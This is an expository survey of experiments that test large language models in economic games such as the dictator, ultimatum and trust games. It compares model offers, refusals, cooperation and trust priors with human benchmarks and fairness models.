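# Trust, Fairness and Cooperation in Language Models, from Economic Games to Defence Advice

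## The games, the human benchmarks and how models are tested

Large language models are AI systems trained first to predict text and then to work as assistants. Since 2023, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have been testing these models for generosity, trust and cooperation, using experiments from behavioural economics, the field that studies how people choose in practice. The experiments are small games for money in which one player's choice changes what another player gets, and researchers have long used them to measure the same traits in people.

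How a model treats other parties begins to matter when it acts for someone rather than only drafting emails. Companies already let models buy goods, negotiate contracts and handle disputes (Affonso, 2026, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*). A model that splits every surplus evenly will get its client a different deal from one that takes whatever the other side will concede, and two models of the second kind may fail to reach a deal. When someone asks a model what to offer a business partner, or how a rival government will respond to a concession, the answer also depends on how much weight the model gives to the other side's interests and on what it expects the other side to do.

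### Five games

Each game below has an obvious choice for a player who cares only about their own payoff. The games are useful because many people choose something else.

In the dictator game, one player receives 10 and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. A purely self-interested player would give nothing. The recipient cannot reward a gift or punish a refusal, so researchers read giving as altruism or a preference for equality.

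The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer offers a responder some of the 10. If the responder accepts an offer of 2, the proposer keeps 8. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A self-interested responder therefore accepts any positive amount, and a self-interested proposer who knows this offers as little as possible.

In the trust game, an investor starts with 10 and decides how much to send to a second player, often called the banker. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends. If the investor sends 5, the banker receives 15. If the banker then sends back 6, the investor ends up with 11 and the banker with 9. The return ratio is the share of the tripled amount that the banker sends back, in this case 6/15, or 40%. Any ratio above one third leaves the investor better off than sending nothing. A self-interested banker returns nothing, so a self-interested investor who foresees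 this sends nothing. The two then have 10 between them, when they could have had 30 if the investor had sent everything.

That argument, called backward induction, starts from the last move and works back to the first. It selects among Nash equilibria, which are sets of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The ultimatum game has more than one. Suppose the responder would refuse anything under 5 and the proposer offers exactly 5. The proposer cannot gain by offering less, and the responder cannot gain by refusing, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Backward induction rules it out, because a self-interested responder who actually faced an offer of 2 would take it, so the threat to refuse is empty. It leaves the "subgame-perfect" equilibrium, in which the proposer keeps nearly everything and the responder agrees. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026)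 uses this equilibrium as its benchmark.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 against 3 if the other cooperates, 1 against 0 if the other defects), so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. A situation in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate is called a social dilemma.

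Self-interested players still defect in a repeated game if they know when it ends. In round 10 of 10, no later rounds remain to influence, so both defect. Round 9 then cannot influence round 10, so both defect there as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each player ends with 10 points, where steady cooperation would have brought 30. Cooperation can be worthwhile when the ending is uncertain. Against a partner who cooperates until the first betrayal and defects forever after, betrayal gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round, so it is worth continuing to cooperate as long as the chance of another round is at least one half.

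The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Four players start with 10 units each and choose how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each unit contributed returns 0.4 to every player, including the contributor. Everyone ends with 16 if all four contribute everything, compared with 10 if nobody contributes. But a player who keeps all 10 while the other three contribute everything ends with 22, and the contributors get 12. Since a player loses 0.6 on each unit contributed, a purely self-interested player again contributes nothing.

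### Writing fairness into the payoffs

A responder who turns down 2 out of 10 pays 2 to make sure the proposer gets nothing. Own payoff cannot be all that such a person cares about. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a compact way to describe what else might count. For a player who receives x while the other player receives y, utility is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

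The α term lowers the player's utility in proportion to how far the player is behind the other, and the β term lowers it in proportion to how far the player is ahead. With both at zero, the player is purely self-interested. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is no larger than α, since people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. They also assumed that β is below 1, since few people would destroy their own money just to reduce a lead.

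A responder offered 2 out of 10 can accept, which leaves them 6 behind and is worth 2 − 6α, or refuse, which gives both players 0 and is worth 0. They refuse if α exceeds 1/3, which makes 2 − 6α negative. An offer of 4 leaves a gap of only 2, so the responder refuses it only if α exceeds 2. A moderately envious responder therefore refuses very low offers but accepts nearly equal ones. In the dictator game, the choice depends on β. Handing over one unit costs the dictator 1 and shrinks their lead by 2, so they give if β exceeds 1/2 and keep giving until the split is even.

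The prisoner's dilemma changes more. Against a partner who cooperates, defecting is worth 5 − 5β and cooperating is worth 3, so a player with β above 0.4 prefers to cooperate. Against a partner who defects, the same player still defects. For two such players, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. A cooperative choice therefore reflects both a player's preferences and its expectations. Likewise, a generous offer in the ultimatum game may come from a preference for equality or from fear of refusal, and only a comparison with the dictator game, where nobody can refuse, begins to separate the two.

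The formula also includes only amounts. It has no term for how the other player has behaved, so it cannot by itself describe reciprocity (answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection).

### What people do

The human benchmarks come from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) combines 75 ultimatum game results from 37 papers. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) covers 162 replications of the trust game with more than 23,000 participants. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of the dictator game covers about 25 years of experiments. Affonso gathers baselines for trust, the prisoner's dilemma and public goods from the earlier literature.

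| Game and decision | Pure self-interest | Human average | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator: share given | 0% | about 28% | Engel |
| Ultimatum: share offered | close to 0% | about 40% | Oosterbeek and colleagues |
| Ultimatum: offers refused | none | 16% | Oosterbeek and colleagues |
| Trust: share of endowment sent | 0% | about 50% | Affonso |
| Trust: return ratio | 0% | about 37% | Affonso |
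| One-shot prisoner's dilemma: cooperation rate | 0% | about 37% | Affonso |
| Repeated dilemma, known last round: cooperation rate | 0% | 10 to 20% | Affonso |
| Public goods: share of endowment contributed | 0% | about 38% | Affonso |

With a return ratio of 37% on a tripled transfer, the investor gets back about 1.11 for every unit sent. Trusting a stranger in these experiments therefore roughly breaks even, and people who send half their money gain little by doing so.

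The averages also depend on the procedure. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that proposers offer a smaller share when the sum is larger. Dictator giving is especially sensitive to procedure: it falls by about half when not even the experimenter can tell who gave what, and it rose to 52% in an experiment where dictators could identify the recipient. Averages also vary between populations. *Social preferences across different populations*, a set of meta-analyses of the ultimatum and dictator games, discusses field studies in which people with more exposure to markets made higher offers. An average can also match almost no one's actual choice, because in most games human choices cluster at several points, with a sizeable group at the selfish extreme. A model that gives exactly the mean every time therefore does not behave like a population of people.

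### One trial with a model

In Affonso's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a program sends the model a text prompt that begins with the rules. The model and another player each choose option J or option F in each of 10 rounds. The rules also give the points for each of the four possible outcomes, such as 3 points each if both players choose J. The prompt then lists the history, with one line for each round already played, and ends with a request for this round's choice. After the model answers, the program works out the points, adds a line to the history and sends the whole text again for the next round.

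A model retains nothing from earlier rounds or runs unless the experimenter includes it in the prompt, which allows designs that would fail with people. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) gave the same simulated respondent every version of a question in turn, a manipulation that a human subject would probably have noticed.

The letters J and F stand in for "cooperate" and "defect", words that carry moral weight and might prompt a model to repeat text about the game from its training data. Affonso draws the labels at random from six pairs of letters and shuffles the order of the options. Shuffling guards against a model's tendency to pick an option because of its position. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues found that several smaller open models picked the first option more than 95% of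 the time, and left those models out of the main experiments.

The other player may be a second model, a copy of the same model, a person, or a short program with a fixed rule such as "always defect". Results depend on the opponent, since a model that reciprocates will look cooperative against a friendly program and hostile against an aggressive one. In Affonso's study, 16 models played one another in every pairing, with five trials per combination, while nine more advanced models played only fixed programs, with one trial per combination. Cooperation rates from the two groups are therefore not strictly comparable.

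Results also depend on the sampling temperature, which sets how the program picks from the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next piece of text. At 0 it takes the most probable one. At 1 it draws in proportion to the probabilities, so a model that puts 70% on J will choose J in about seven runs out of ten. Akata and colleagues used 0 and accepted a one-token answer, a single letter. Affonso used 1, as did Horton and colleagues in their dictator games. At 0, a model that puts 70% on J gives the same answer as one that puts 99% on it, so a figure measured at one temperature does not apply at the other.

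Researchers repeat each trial many times. Araujo and Uhlig ran each ultimatum prompt 50 times, with a fresh context each time. They had planned 100 repetitions but ran fewer because the answers varied so little. They discarded replies in which the two shares did not add up to the total. *A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023) ran 30 sessions for each role in each game. This repetition shows how consistently one model answers one prompt. As Mei and colleagues note, the spread in the human data comes from differences between people, while the spread in a chatbot's data is closer to what one person might show if asked the same thing repeatedly.

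Finally, the models receive no real payment. Mei and colleagues asked chatbots how they would behave, and other teams award points that buy nothing. Akata and colleagues tested whether the unit mattered by replacing points with dollars or coins. Against a partner who defected once and then cooperated, GPT-4's rate of joint cooperation stayed at 10% or below in all but two of the variants, both of which used coins. This is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on wording, but it doesn't show how real stakes would affect it. Johnson and Mislin found that people send different amounts in trust games when payment is random and when the counterpart is simulated. Model trials typically involve no payment and often use a simulated counterpart, so a gap between a model and the human average may partly reflect these conditions.

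### What "preference" can mean here

Economists infer preferences from choices. If a person's choices are consistent with maximising some quantity, that quantity describes their preferences, whatever they were thinking. In a model, a social preference is a disposition, inferred from its choices, to give weight to other players' payoffs, to equality or to how others have behaved. This definition makes no claim about feelings or wishes. It is useful if it predicts choices in games the researcher has not yet run. Whether game trials measure anything that stable is a separate and contested question.

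To estimate how much weight players give their own payoff, Mei and colleagues assumed that a player maximises b times their own payoff plus (1 − b) times the partner's. A b of 1 is pure selfishness, and a b of 0.5 gives both players equal weight. For each value of b, they calculated the best result a player with that goal could expect against a typical human partner and measured how far the chatbot's choices fell short of it. They then chose the b with the smallest average squared shortfall. The best-fitting b was 0.5 for both chatbots and 0.6 for the human subjects, though the fit was much looser for the humans.

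Summarising GPT-4's behaviour in this single number raises two difficulties. In the ultimatum game alone, the best fit was b = 1, complete selfishness, although GPT-4 as proposer offered an even split. A selfish proposer could still sensibly make that offer, because people refuse low ones. In the dictator game, b = 0.5 cannot explain why GPT-4 gave away exactly half, because a player who weighs both payoffs equally does not care how a fixed sum is divided. Explaining the even split requires some dislike of inequality, as in the Fehr–Schmidt formula, so Mei and colleagues tried a second, curved function that distinguishes equal from unequal splits.

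Instructions can replace a model's preferences. Horton and colleagues told models that they cared only about fairness, only about the total payoff or only about their own payoff, and with a few exceptions the models chose accordingly. Without such instructions, Llama-3-70B tended to favour its own payoff, while GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek tended to favour the larger total. A trial without such instructions therefore measures a default, which the user or the company deploying the model can override.

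Another worry is that a model trained on the literature about these games might repeat published results without any disposition of its own. Horton and colleagues provide evidence against the simplest version of this. The dictator experiment they copied was almost certainly in the training data of every model they used, but the uninstructed models still chose quite differently from the original human subjects.

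### The first experiments

Horton's first draft, in 2023, used versions of GPT-3, a model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. Horton proposed studying people by using a model as a cheap simulated subject, called *Homo silicus*, on which economists might try out an experiment before paying for the real one. Mei and colleagues studied the models themselves, comparing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 88,595 people, mostly students, who had played the same games on a teaching platform. In the first round of a five-round prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated in 91.7% of sessions and GPT-3.5 in 76.7%, compared with 45.1% of the people. The paper's best-known claim, that GPT-4 is statistically indistinguishable from a random human, is based only on how common its choices were among people. Each comparison drew one choice from the chatbot and one from a person, and the choice more common among people won, so a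 chatbot that always made the most common human choice would never lose.

Akata and colleagues, in a study submitted in 2023 and published in 2025, tested GPT-4 in games of ten rounds. GPT-4 began by cooperating, but after a single defection it never cooperated again, even when its partner cooperated in every later round. When it was told in advance that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round. When it was told instead that other players sometimes make mistakes, it went back to cooperating. Mei and colleagues had also seen GPT-4 answer a defection with a defection, but in their sessions the chatbots often returned to cooperation even while the other player kept defecting. The two teams used different prompts and games of different lengths, and neither study can show which of these differences made GPT-4 more forgiving in Mei and colleagues' sessions.

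## Fairness: how models divide money

Human proposers in the ultimatum game offer about 40% of the money on average. Average offers from the six models that Araujo and Uhlig tested ranged from 7.5% to 67.9%, and the most generous regularly offered more than half.

The models divided $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000, with four versions of the prompt at each stake. In two versions, the model had the money and divided it with either a person or another AI model. In the other two, a user had the money and asked the model how much to propose to a person or an AI. The model gave a short rationale, an amount to keep and an amount to distribute. In separate prompts, it played the responder and named the lowest share it would accept. GPT-5 mini is a small commercial model from OpenAI. The other five are open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and ran on a laptop.

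| Model | Average offer | Change in offer when the stake rises tenfold | Lowest share it would accept, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | no clear change | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | +5.7 points | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 33.1% | −5.1 points | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −9.3 points | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | −5.5 points | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −13.2 points | 36.3% |

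Four of the six models offered a smaller share when the sum was larger, as people do. The Fehr–Schmidt formula doesn't predict this, because multiplying every amount by a thousand also multiplies every utility by a thousand, so the preferred share stays the same. Something else must explain the smaller share, such as a belief that few responders would reject 20% of $10,000.

### Playing for itself and advising a user

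Llama 3.3 70B's average offer of 44% looks close to human, but it combines very high offers with very low ones. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that, with a $10 pie and an AI responder, the model offers 91.6% when it plays for itself and advises a user to offer about 20%. Their most detailed regression, which lets stakes and player types interact, puts the advice to a user facing an AI below 8% at every stake. The model may give away its own money freely and protect the user's, but some of the difference could come from the prompts, because only those that ask for advice begin by describing "an economic problem".

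The other models reacted less to this change. When advising a user, DeepSeek and GPT-5 mini lowered their offers by 10 to 13 points, Llama 3.2 lowered its offers by 5, and Gemma and Mistral barely changed theirs.

Offers also depended on whether the responder was a person or an AI. DeepSeek offered people 27 points more than it offered AIs, Llama 3.2 offered them 13 more, and GPT-5 mini and Mistral about 7 more. That makes sense if people are more likely than machines to refuse a low offer. Gemma, however, offered people 24 points less. Its advice to users who faced an AI was even stranger, since the detailed regression implies an offer near zero from $10 and about 86% from $10,000.

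Araujo and Uhlig compared each of these offers with the one that would have earned the proposer the most. They assumed that people accept 25% or more and refuse anything less, and that an AI responder has the proposing model's own stated threshold. Playing for itself against an AI, Llama 3.3 gave up 96% of what it could have earned, because it offered nearly everything. GPT-5 mini's offers are the closest to the subgame-perfect equilibrium, but when it advised a user facing a person, its offers were so low that the assumed responder usually refused, and the user lost about 92% of the possible payoff. DeepSeek advised users facing an AI to offer about 10%, which is less than the model itself would have accepted from a person, so the calculation treats all of these offers as refused.

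Much of this result comes from the all-or-nothing thresholds. Some people accept offers of 10% or 20%, so GPT-5 mini's loss against people would be smaller than 92%. Llama's loss doesn't depend on the threshold in the same way, because nobody needs to be offered 92% before they accept.

### Refusing low offers

A responder's threshold gives an estimate of α, the dislike of getting less than the other player. A responder offered a share s of the pie gets s − α(1 − 2s) by accepting and 0 by refusing. They are indifferent when α = s/(1 − 2s), so a threshold of 10% implies an α of about 0.13 and a threshold of 46.7% implies an α of about 7. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates α in a similar way, from the lowest offer that a model accepts more than half the time.

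No single α would fit the behaviour of some models. Llama 3.2 3B required at least half in most conditions but accepted small amounts when it played for itself against another AI. In the detailed regression, the smallest share Llama 3.3 accepts in that condition rises from about 2% of $10 to about 53% of $10,000, although refusing costs far more at the higher stake.

Naming a minimum acceptable offer is also different from refusing a real one. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) gave twelve small open models actual offers of 10 to 50 points out of 100, with twenty games at each level. The models played both under the ordinary rules and under a rule that gave the responder 40 points for refusing. Under the new rule, a responder who only wants points should refuse anything below 40.

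Only a 7-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 put its threshold at 40 under the new rule. It refused offers of 37 and below in more than 95% of games and accepted 40 and above. It was also the only reasoning model in the set, meaning a model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both rules, even 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B refused nearly every offer under the ordinary rules, where refusing earns nothing. None of these three models was responding to the payoffs, but average refusal rates would make Qwen3-8B look selfish and the other two look strongly committed to fairness.

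Qwen3-32B is harder to interpret. It had no threshold under the ordinary rules. Under the new rule it refused 30 and accepted 33, even though accepting 33 gave it 7 points fewer than refusing would have. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a memorised boundary, because human responders are often said to refuse offers below about a third. Inequality aversion could produce the same choices. If the proposer gets nothing after a refusal, the responder ends up 40 points ahead, an outcome it values at 40(1 − β). With a β of 0.2 that is 32, so a responder with an α of zero would refuse 30 and accept 33. Such a player would mind being ahead but not behind, contrary to what Fehr and Schmidt assumed about people.

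### Offers above half

A proposer with Fehr–Schmidt preferences never gives away more than half. A high enough β makes the proposer give until the split is even. If the proposer gives a share s above one half of a pie of 1, the proposer has less than the responder and gets utility (1 − s) − α(2s − 1). Each further unit given then lowers utility by 1 + 2α, which is always positive because α is at least zero.

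The responder's veto doesn't change the result if the responder has the same kind of preferences. An even split gives them money and no inequality, so they accept it, and a proposer who knows this has no reason to offer more. Mistral's offer of 62%, Llama 3.2's of 68% and Llama 3.3's of 92% therefore need some other explanation, as does the 60% that Qwen2.5-7B offered in Bin Tareaf's runs.

One possible explanation is that the model values the other player's payoff above its own. If utility is a weighted sum of the two payoffs, a model that puts more than half the weight on the other player will give everything away. Llama 3.3 comes close to this when it plays for itself. Its low offers on behalf of users also fit, if it values its own winnings little and the user's a great deal. But such a player should accept any offer, since refusing hurts the other side, and Llama 3.3 accepts any offer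 at $10 but not at $10,000. The explanation fails for Mistral, which gave away 62% on average but would refuse an offer of 40%, depriving the other player of 60%. Mistral was also just as generous with a user's money as with its own.

The models' own rationales support the idea that they make high offers to avoid refusal. Many describe refusal as the main risk and generosity as protection against it. In one, Mistral advised a user to keep $1 and offer an AI $9 to maximise the chance of a non-zero result. Araujo and Uhlig first suggested that training on human ratings may have made some models too polite, but their revised abstract instead attributes the high offers to the risk of refusal.

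Offering $9 out of $10 to avoid refusal makes financial sense only if the proposer expects an even split to be refused more than four times in five, since keeping $1 for certain beats keeping $5 with probability p only if p is below 0.2. No model's own average threshold for accepting an offer reached one half. Fear of refusal can therefore explain these offers only if the model is trying to secure a deal with little regard for what it is worth. Even then, the strategy could backfire with people. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) notes that responders can see extremely generous offers as manipulative and often reject them. A model's stated rationale is also weak evidence of what produced its offer, as Araujo and Uhlig themselves warn.

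Some models may have misread the task. The prompt gives the model $10 "to distribute between" itself and the other player, which means dividing the whole sum, but in the answer form "distribute" means only the other player's share. A model that wrote 10 under "distribute" and 0 under "keep" may have meant that it was dividing all $10, and its answer would still pass the check that the two amounts add up to the total. This could explain some offers of 100%, but not Mistral's advice to keep $1, which specifies who gets what. Other rationales show confusion about the game. Some call it zero-sum, although a refusal leaves both players with nothing, and some recommend tit-for-tat even though the game has only one round.

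So the best explanation may differ by model, with Llama 3.3 giving no weight to its own winnings and Mistral putting agreement above everything else. A dictator game, in which the other player can't reject the split, would help to tell these explanations apart, but Araujo and Uhlig didn't run one.

### Generosity or strategy

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) ran both games on ten other models in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*. A proposer who understands the responder's veto should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game, and any extra is strategic.

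The design copies a 2011 field experiment by the economist Steffen Andersen and colleagues in northeast India, where low wages allowed very high stakes. The sums to be divided there ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of local pay. Polachek and colleagues also tested a sum of 200,000 rupees, told each model that it already had either nothing or 493 rupees, and collected 150 answers in each condition.

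The human benchmark in this design is unusually low. Andersen's proposers offered 19% on average, falling from 24% of the smallest sum to 12% of the largest, compared with the usual human average of 40%. The instructions, which the models also received, point out that a responder who wants money should accept any offer, so the proposer earns the most by making the smallest one. A model that offers 38% therefore counts as generous here, though it would be ordinary by the usual human standard.

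The table shows averages over the four stakes that people also faced. Its model names follow the paper's appendix, which lists the versions that were run. The model that the paper calls GPT-5.1 was GPT-5, and the one it calls Opus 4.1 was Claude Opus 4.5.

| Model | Given as dictator | Offered in the ultimatum game | Higher offer when the other player can refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 31% | 45% | yes |
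| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 38% | yes |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 28% | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4% | 20% | yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 37% | no |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 34% | no |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 23% | no |
| Kimi K1.5 | 37% | 6% | no |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 2% | no |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both pass the test. Without the veto, Opus cuts most of its offer, so the offer was mainly strategic, while GPT-5 still gives about two thirds as much. DeepSeek-R1 also passes, but it offers almost nothing. Its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee, though its written reasoning does cover how little it can safely offer. In one example with 20 rupees at stake, the model wrote that people often reject offers below 20%, switched between several amounts and settled on 5.

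The remaining models gave more in the dictator game, where the recipient has no say, than in the ultimatum game. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models failed to tell the two games apart, but the wording of the prompts may also explain the result. Both prompts state that the smallest gift earns the most, but the argument for this is much longer in the ultimatum prompt. A model that tends to follow hints in its instructions would therefore offer less in that game. GPT-4's drop from 49% to 23% may reflect this tendency more than a failure to understand the veto. This also makes the result for the five models that passed more convincing, since they raised their offers despite a stronger push to lower them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a borderline case, because at 2,000 rupees it gave 20% as dictator and 40% in the ultimatum game, but at the other stakes it gave more as dictator.

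Four models offered more than Andersen's human proposers at every stake, two offered less at every stake, and four offered more at some stakes and less at others. People's offers fell by about 4.6 percentage points with each tenfold rise in the stake. Claude Opus 4.5's average offer was close to the human average, but it offered 23% of 20 rupees, 37% of 200, 8% of 2,000 and 14% of 20,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offers fell steadily, and it offered just 6% of the smallest stake.

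Background facts that had no clear effect on people also changed the models' offers. Nine of the ten models offered less when told that they already had 493 rupees, with drops of about 15 points for GPT-4 and Kimi. Polachek and colleagues also added a sentence that repeated the prompt's opening request to respond as if human. This raised Kimi's offers by about 30 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by about 21, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 7.

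### Models tested since mid-2026

The extreme offers may be fading. In *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, Gu (2026) repeated Araujo and Uhlig's experiment in June 2026 with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two Gemini models. All five offered between 30% and 47% on average. They offered people 4 to 25 points more than they offered AIs, and as responders they demanded 11 to 26 points more when acting for a person. They still gave up 25 to 63% of the feasible payoff.

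Gu attributes the models' shift towards human norms to successive rounds of training on human ratings. The comparison can't establish that, because the two sets of models differ in much more than training date. Two of the three most generous models in the earlier experiment were very small, while consumer products are usually much larger and have their own instructions. In Bin Tareaf's August 2026 runs, average offers from small open models still ranged from 20% to 60%, and only one of the twelve models came within five percentage points of the human average.

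The other player's identity still affects how newer systems behave. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), how readily GPT-5.6 Sol gave up resources for another AI agent depended on how similar the prompt made the two. It did so much less readily in a setting with repeated evaluation.

Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, tested newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Haiku 5.5. The models played seven roles, three of them from the dictator and ultimatum games. The paper reports averages over all seven, so it gives no offer for any one model. The models' answers clustered on the most common human choices. Several models scored higher than people on Mei and colleagues' test of how typical a choice is, but the spread of their answers didn't match the spread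 of human answers. Every language model in the comparison was further from the human distribution than a program that picks any amount in the range with equal probability.

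## Trust: how models entrust and repay money

In the trust game, the amount the investor sends measures trust, because the banker may not return it. The share the banker returns measures trustworthiness. A player can show one without the other, for example by repaying every stranger who sends money but never sending any to strangers.

An investor who sends x and faces a return ratio r makes a net gain of x(3r − 1), which is zero when r is one third. The human mean in Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis is only slightly higher, at 0.372, so investors gain little on average by trusting. The average ratio varies between experiments, with a standard deviation of 0.114. If these averages follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, about two in five are below one third, and investors in those experiments typically lost money by trusting.

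Because the gain is proportional to x, the amount sent, an investor who cares only about expected money should send everything if they expect to get back more than a third of the tripled amount, and nothing if they expect less. An investor who sends half must also care about something else, such as risk or the other player's payoff, so the amount sent is an imperfect measure of what the investor expects.

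### Why a model sends money

In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether models could stand in for people in trust research. They had each model play 53 invented characters, each with a name, age, job and background, and asked how much of $10 the character would send. GPT-4 sent $6.9 on average, compared with $6.0 for people in an earlier study.

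Xie and colleagues also ran a version in which the money is still tripled but the other player cannot return any. People's transfers fell from $6.0 to $3.6, while GPT-4's fell only from $6.9 to $6.3. The prospect of repayment therefore accounts for about 40% of what people sent and about 9% of what GPT-4 sent. The researchers concluded that GPT-4's trust closely matches human trust, partly because both send more when repayment is possible. But most of GPT-4's transfer looks like a gift, because it sent nearly as much when it could not be repaid.

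In another test, the characters chose between a fixed sum and a risk with a 46% chance of paying off. When the outcome depended on another player, 72% of GPT-4's characters took the risk, but only 21% did when it depended on chance. The human figures were 54% and 29%. Expected returns can't explain the difference for either group, since the odds were identical. Like humans, GPT-4's characters preferred relying on a person to relying on chance, but their preference was stronger.

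### How chatbots repaid trust

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (Google's chatbot, now called Gemini) as both sender and receiver, using the public websites between November 2023 and January 2024. Both players started with 12 points, and the sender could send 0, 4, 8 or 12. The receiver could return any of their points, including the original 12, so the shares returned here are not comparable with the usual 0.372. For example, after a transfer of 6, the receiver holds 30 points and the sender breaks even if the receiver returns 20% of them.

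In a single round, the chatbots and the human participants all sent about half of their points. The chatbots then returned 23% to 32% of what they held, and people returned 17%. As a rough average, a sender who transferred 6 points would therefore gain by getting back about 7 to 10 from a chatbot, but lose by getting back about 5 from a person.

The pattern changed when the same two players met for six rounds. People doubled the share they returned in the first round to 34%, and ChatGPT-4 raised its share to 51%, but Bard and Claude returned only 17% to 21%, less than in the single round. Human senders also raised their next transfer by about 14 points when the receiver returned a share 10 percentage points higher. The chatbots did not adjust their transfers comparably.

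The procedure may explain part of this contrast. In each request, the chatbot played both sides of five complete six-round games, so it may have written out whole games at once instead of reacting to a partner. The human comparison group was also narrow, consisting of 82 women.

Ou and colleagues estimate that the character assigned to a chatbot in a short instruction affected the results 2 to 2.5 times as much as which chatbot was playing. When told to play as a selfish person in the single round, Claude returned nothing and ChatGPT-4 returned 7%. When told to be unselfish, the three chatbots returned between 37% and 50%.

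### What models expect others to return

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, set out to measure a model's expectations directly. They wanted its prior, meaning the return ratios it considers likely before it sees any evidence. They adapted a method called iterated in-context learning, which Zhu and Griffiths introduced in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024). It works as a loop:

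1. The prompt shows five past exchanges, in which investors sent $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9 and the bankers received three times as much.
2. The model predicts what share of a new transfer the banker will return.
3. A program generates five new exchanges from that prediction. If the model answered 0.4, each dollar the banker receives has a 40% chance of going back.
4. The new exchanges replace the old ones in the prompt, and the model predicts again.

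Each prediction combines the five exchanges with the model's prior assumption. The exchanges change on every pass but the assumption doesn't, so the predictions drift towards it.

Yan and colleagues describe this with a Beta-Binomial model. Before seeing any evidence, the player's belief about the return ratio r follows a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. If a banker receives n dollars and returns y of them, the belief changes as follows:

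Beta(α, β) → Beta(α + y, β + n − y)

Here α and β act as counts of the dollars a player has already seen returned and kept, and the mean is α/(α + β). The human distribution (mean 0.372, standard deviation 0.114) is roughly Beta(6.3, 10.7). If a player with this belief sees a banker receive $15 and return nothing, the new belief is Beta(6.3, 25.7), with a mean of 6.3/32, or about 0.20. An investor who expected a small profit now expects to get back about 59 cents for each dollar sent.

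The same arithmetic shows why the loop settles. Bankers receive a total of $75 in the five exchanges, and the human prior counts as another $17, so the prior has a weight of 17/92, or about 18%. If the loop starts at 0.9, the average prediction falls to 0.80 on the first pass and 0.72 on the second, and after 20 passes it is within 0.01 of the prior's mean. Yan and colleagues ran 270 loops of 30 passes for each real model, from starting points between 0.1 and 0.9, and the predictions also typically settled within 20 passes.

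The centre of an elicited prior is more reliable than its width, because the loop recovers the prior's full spread only if the model picks its answer at random from its updated belief. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines the case where a model decides deterministically instead. If a player with the human prior always answered with the updated mean, the answers would still centre around 0.37, but their standard deviation would be about 0.08 instead of 0.114.

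Yan and colleagues tested 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026. GPT-4.1 came closest to the human distribution. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected lower returns than the human mean. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B had priors with two peaks, so their averages would be misleading. Models that ranked higher as general chatbots or scored better on following instructions were not significantly closer to people. Models that gave riskier answers on a safety test were closer (a correlation of −0.58 between risk score and distance from the human distribution, p = 0.039), but this is weak evidence because it is one marginal result out of three comparisons.

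GPT-4.1's resemblance to people also needs qualifying, because the human distribution shows how averages vary between experiments, and individual people vary much more than those averages do.

### From predictions to choices

This study prompts the model to imagine that it is a behavioural economics researcher and to predict what "player B" will return. A model could answer well by recalling published averages, even if it would return a different amount as player B. GPT-5.2's low predictions may reflect pessimism about other players, and they don't show that it would keep more money itself.

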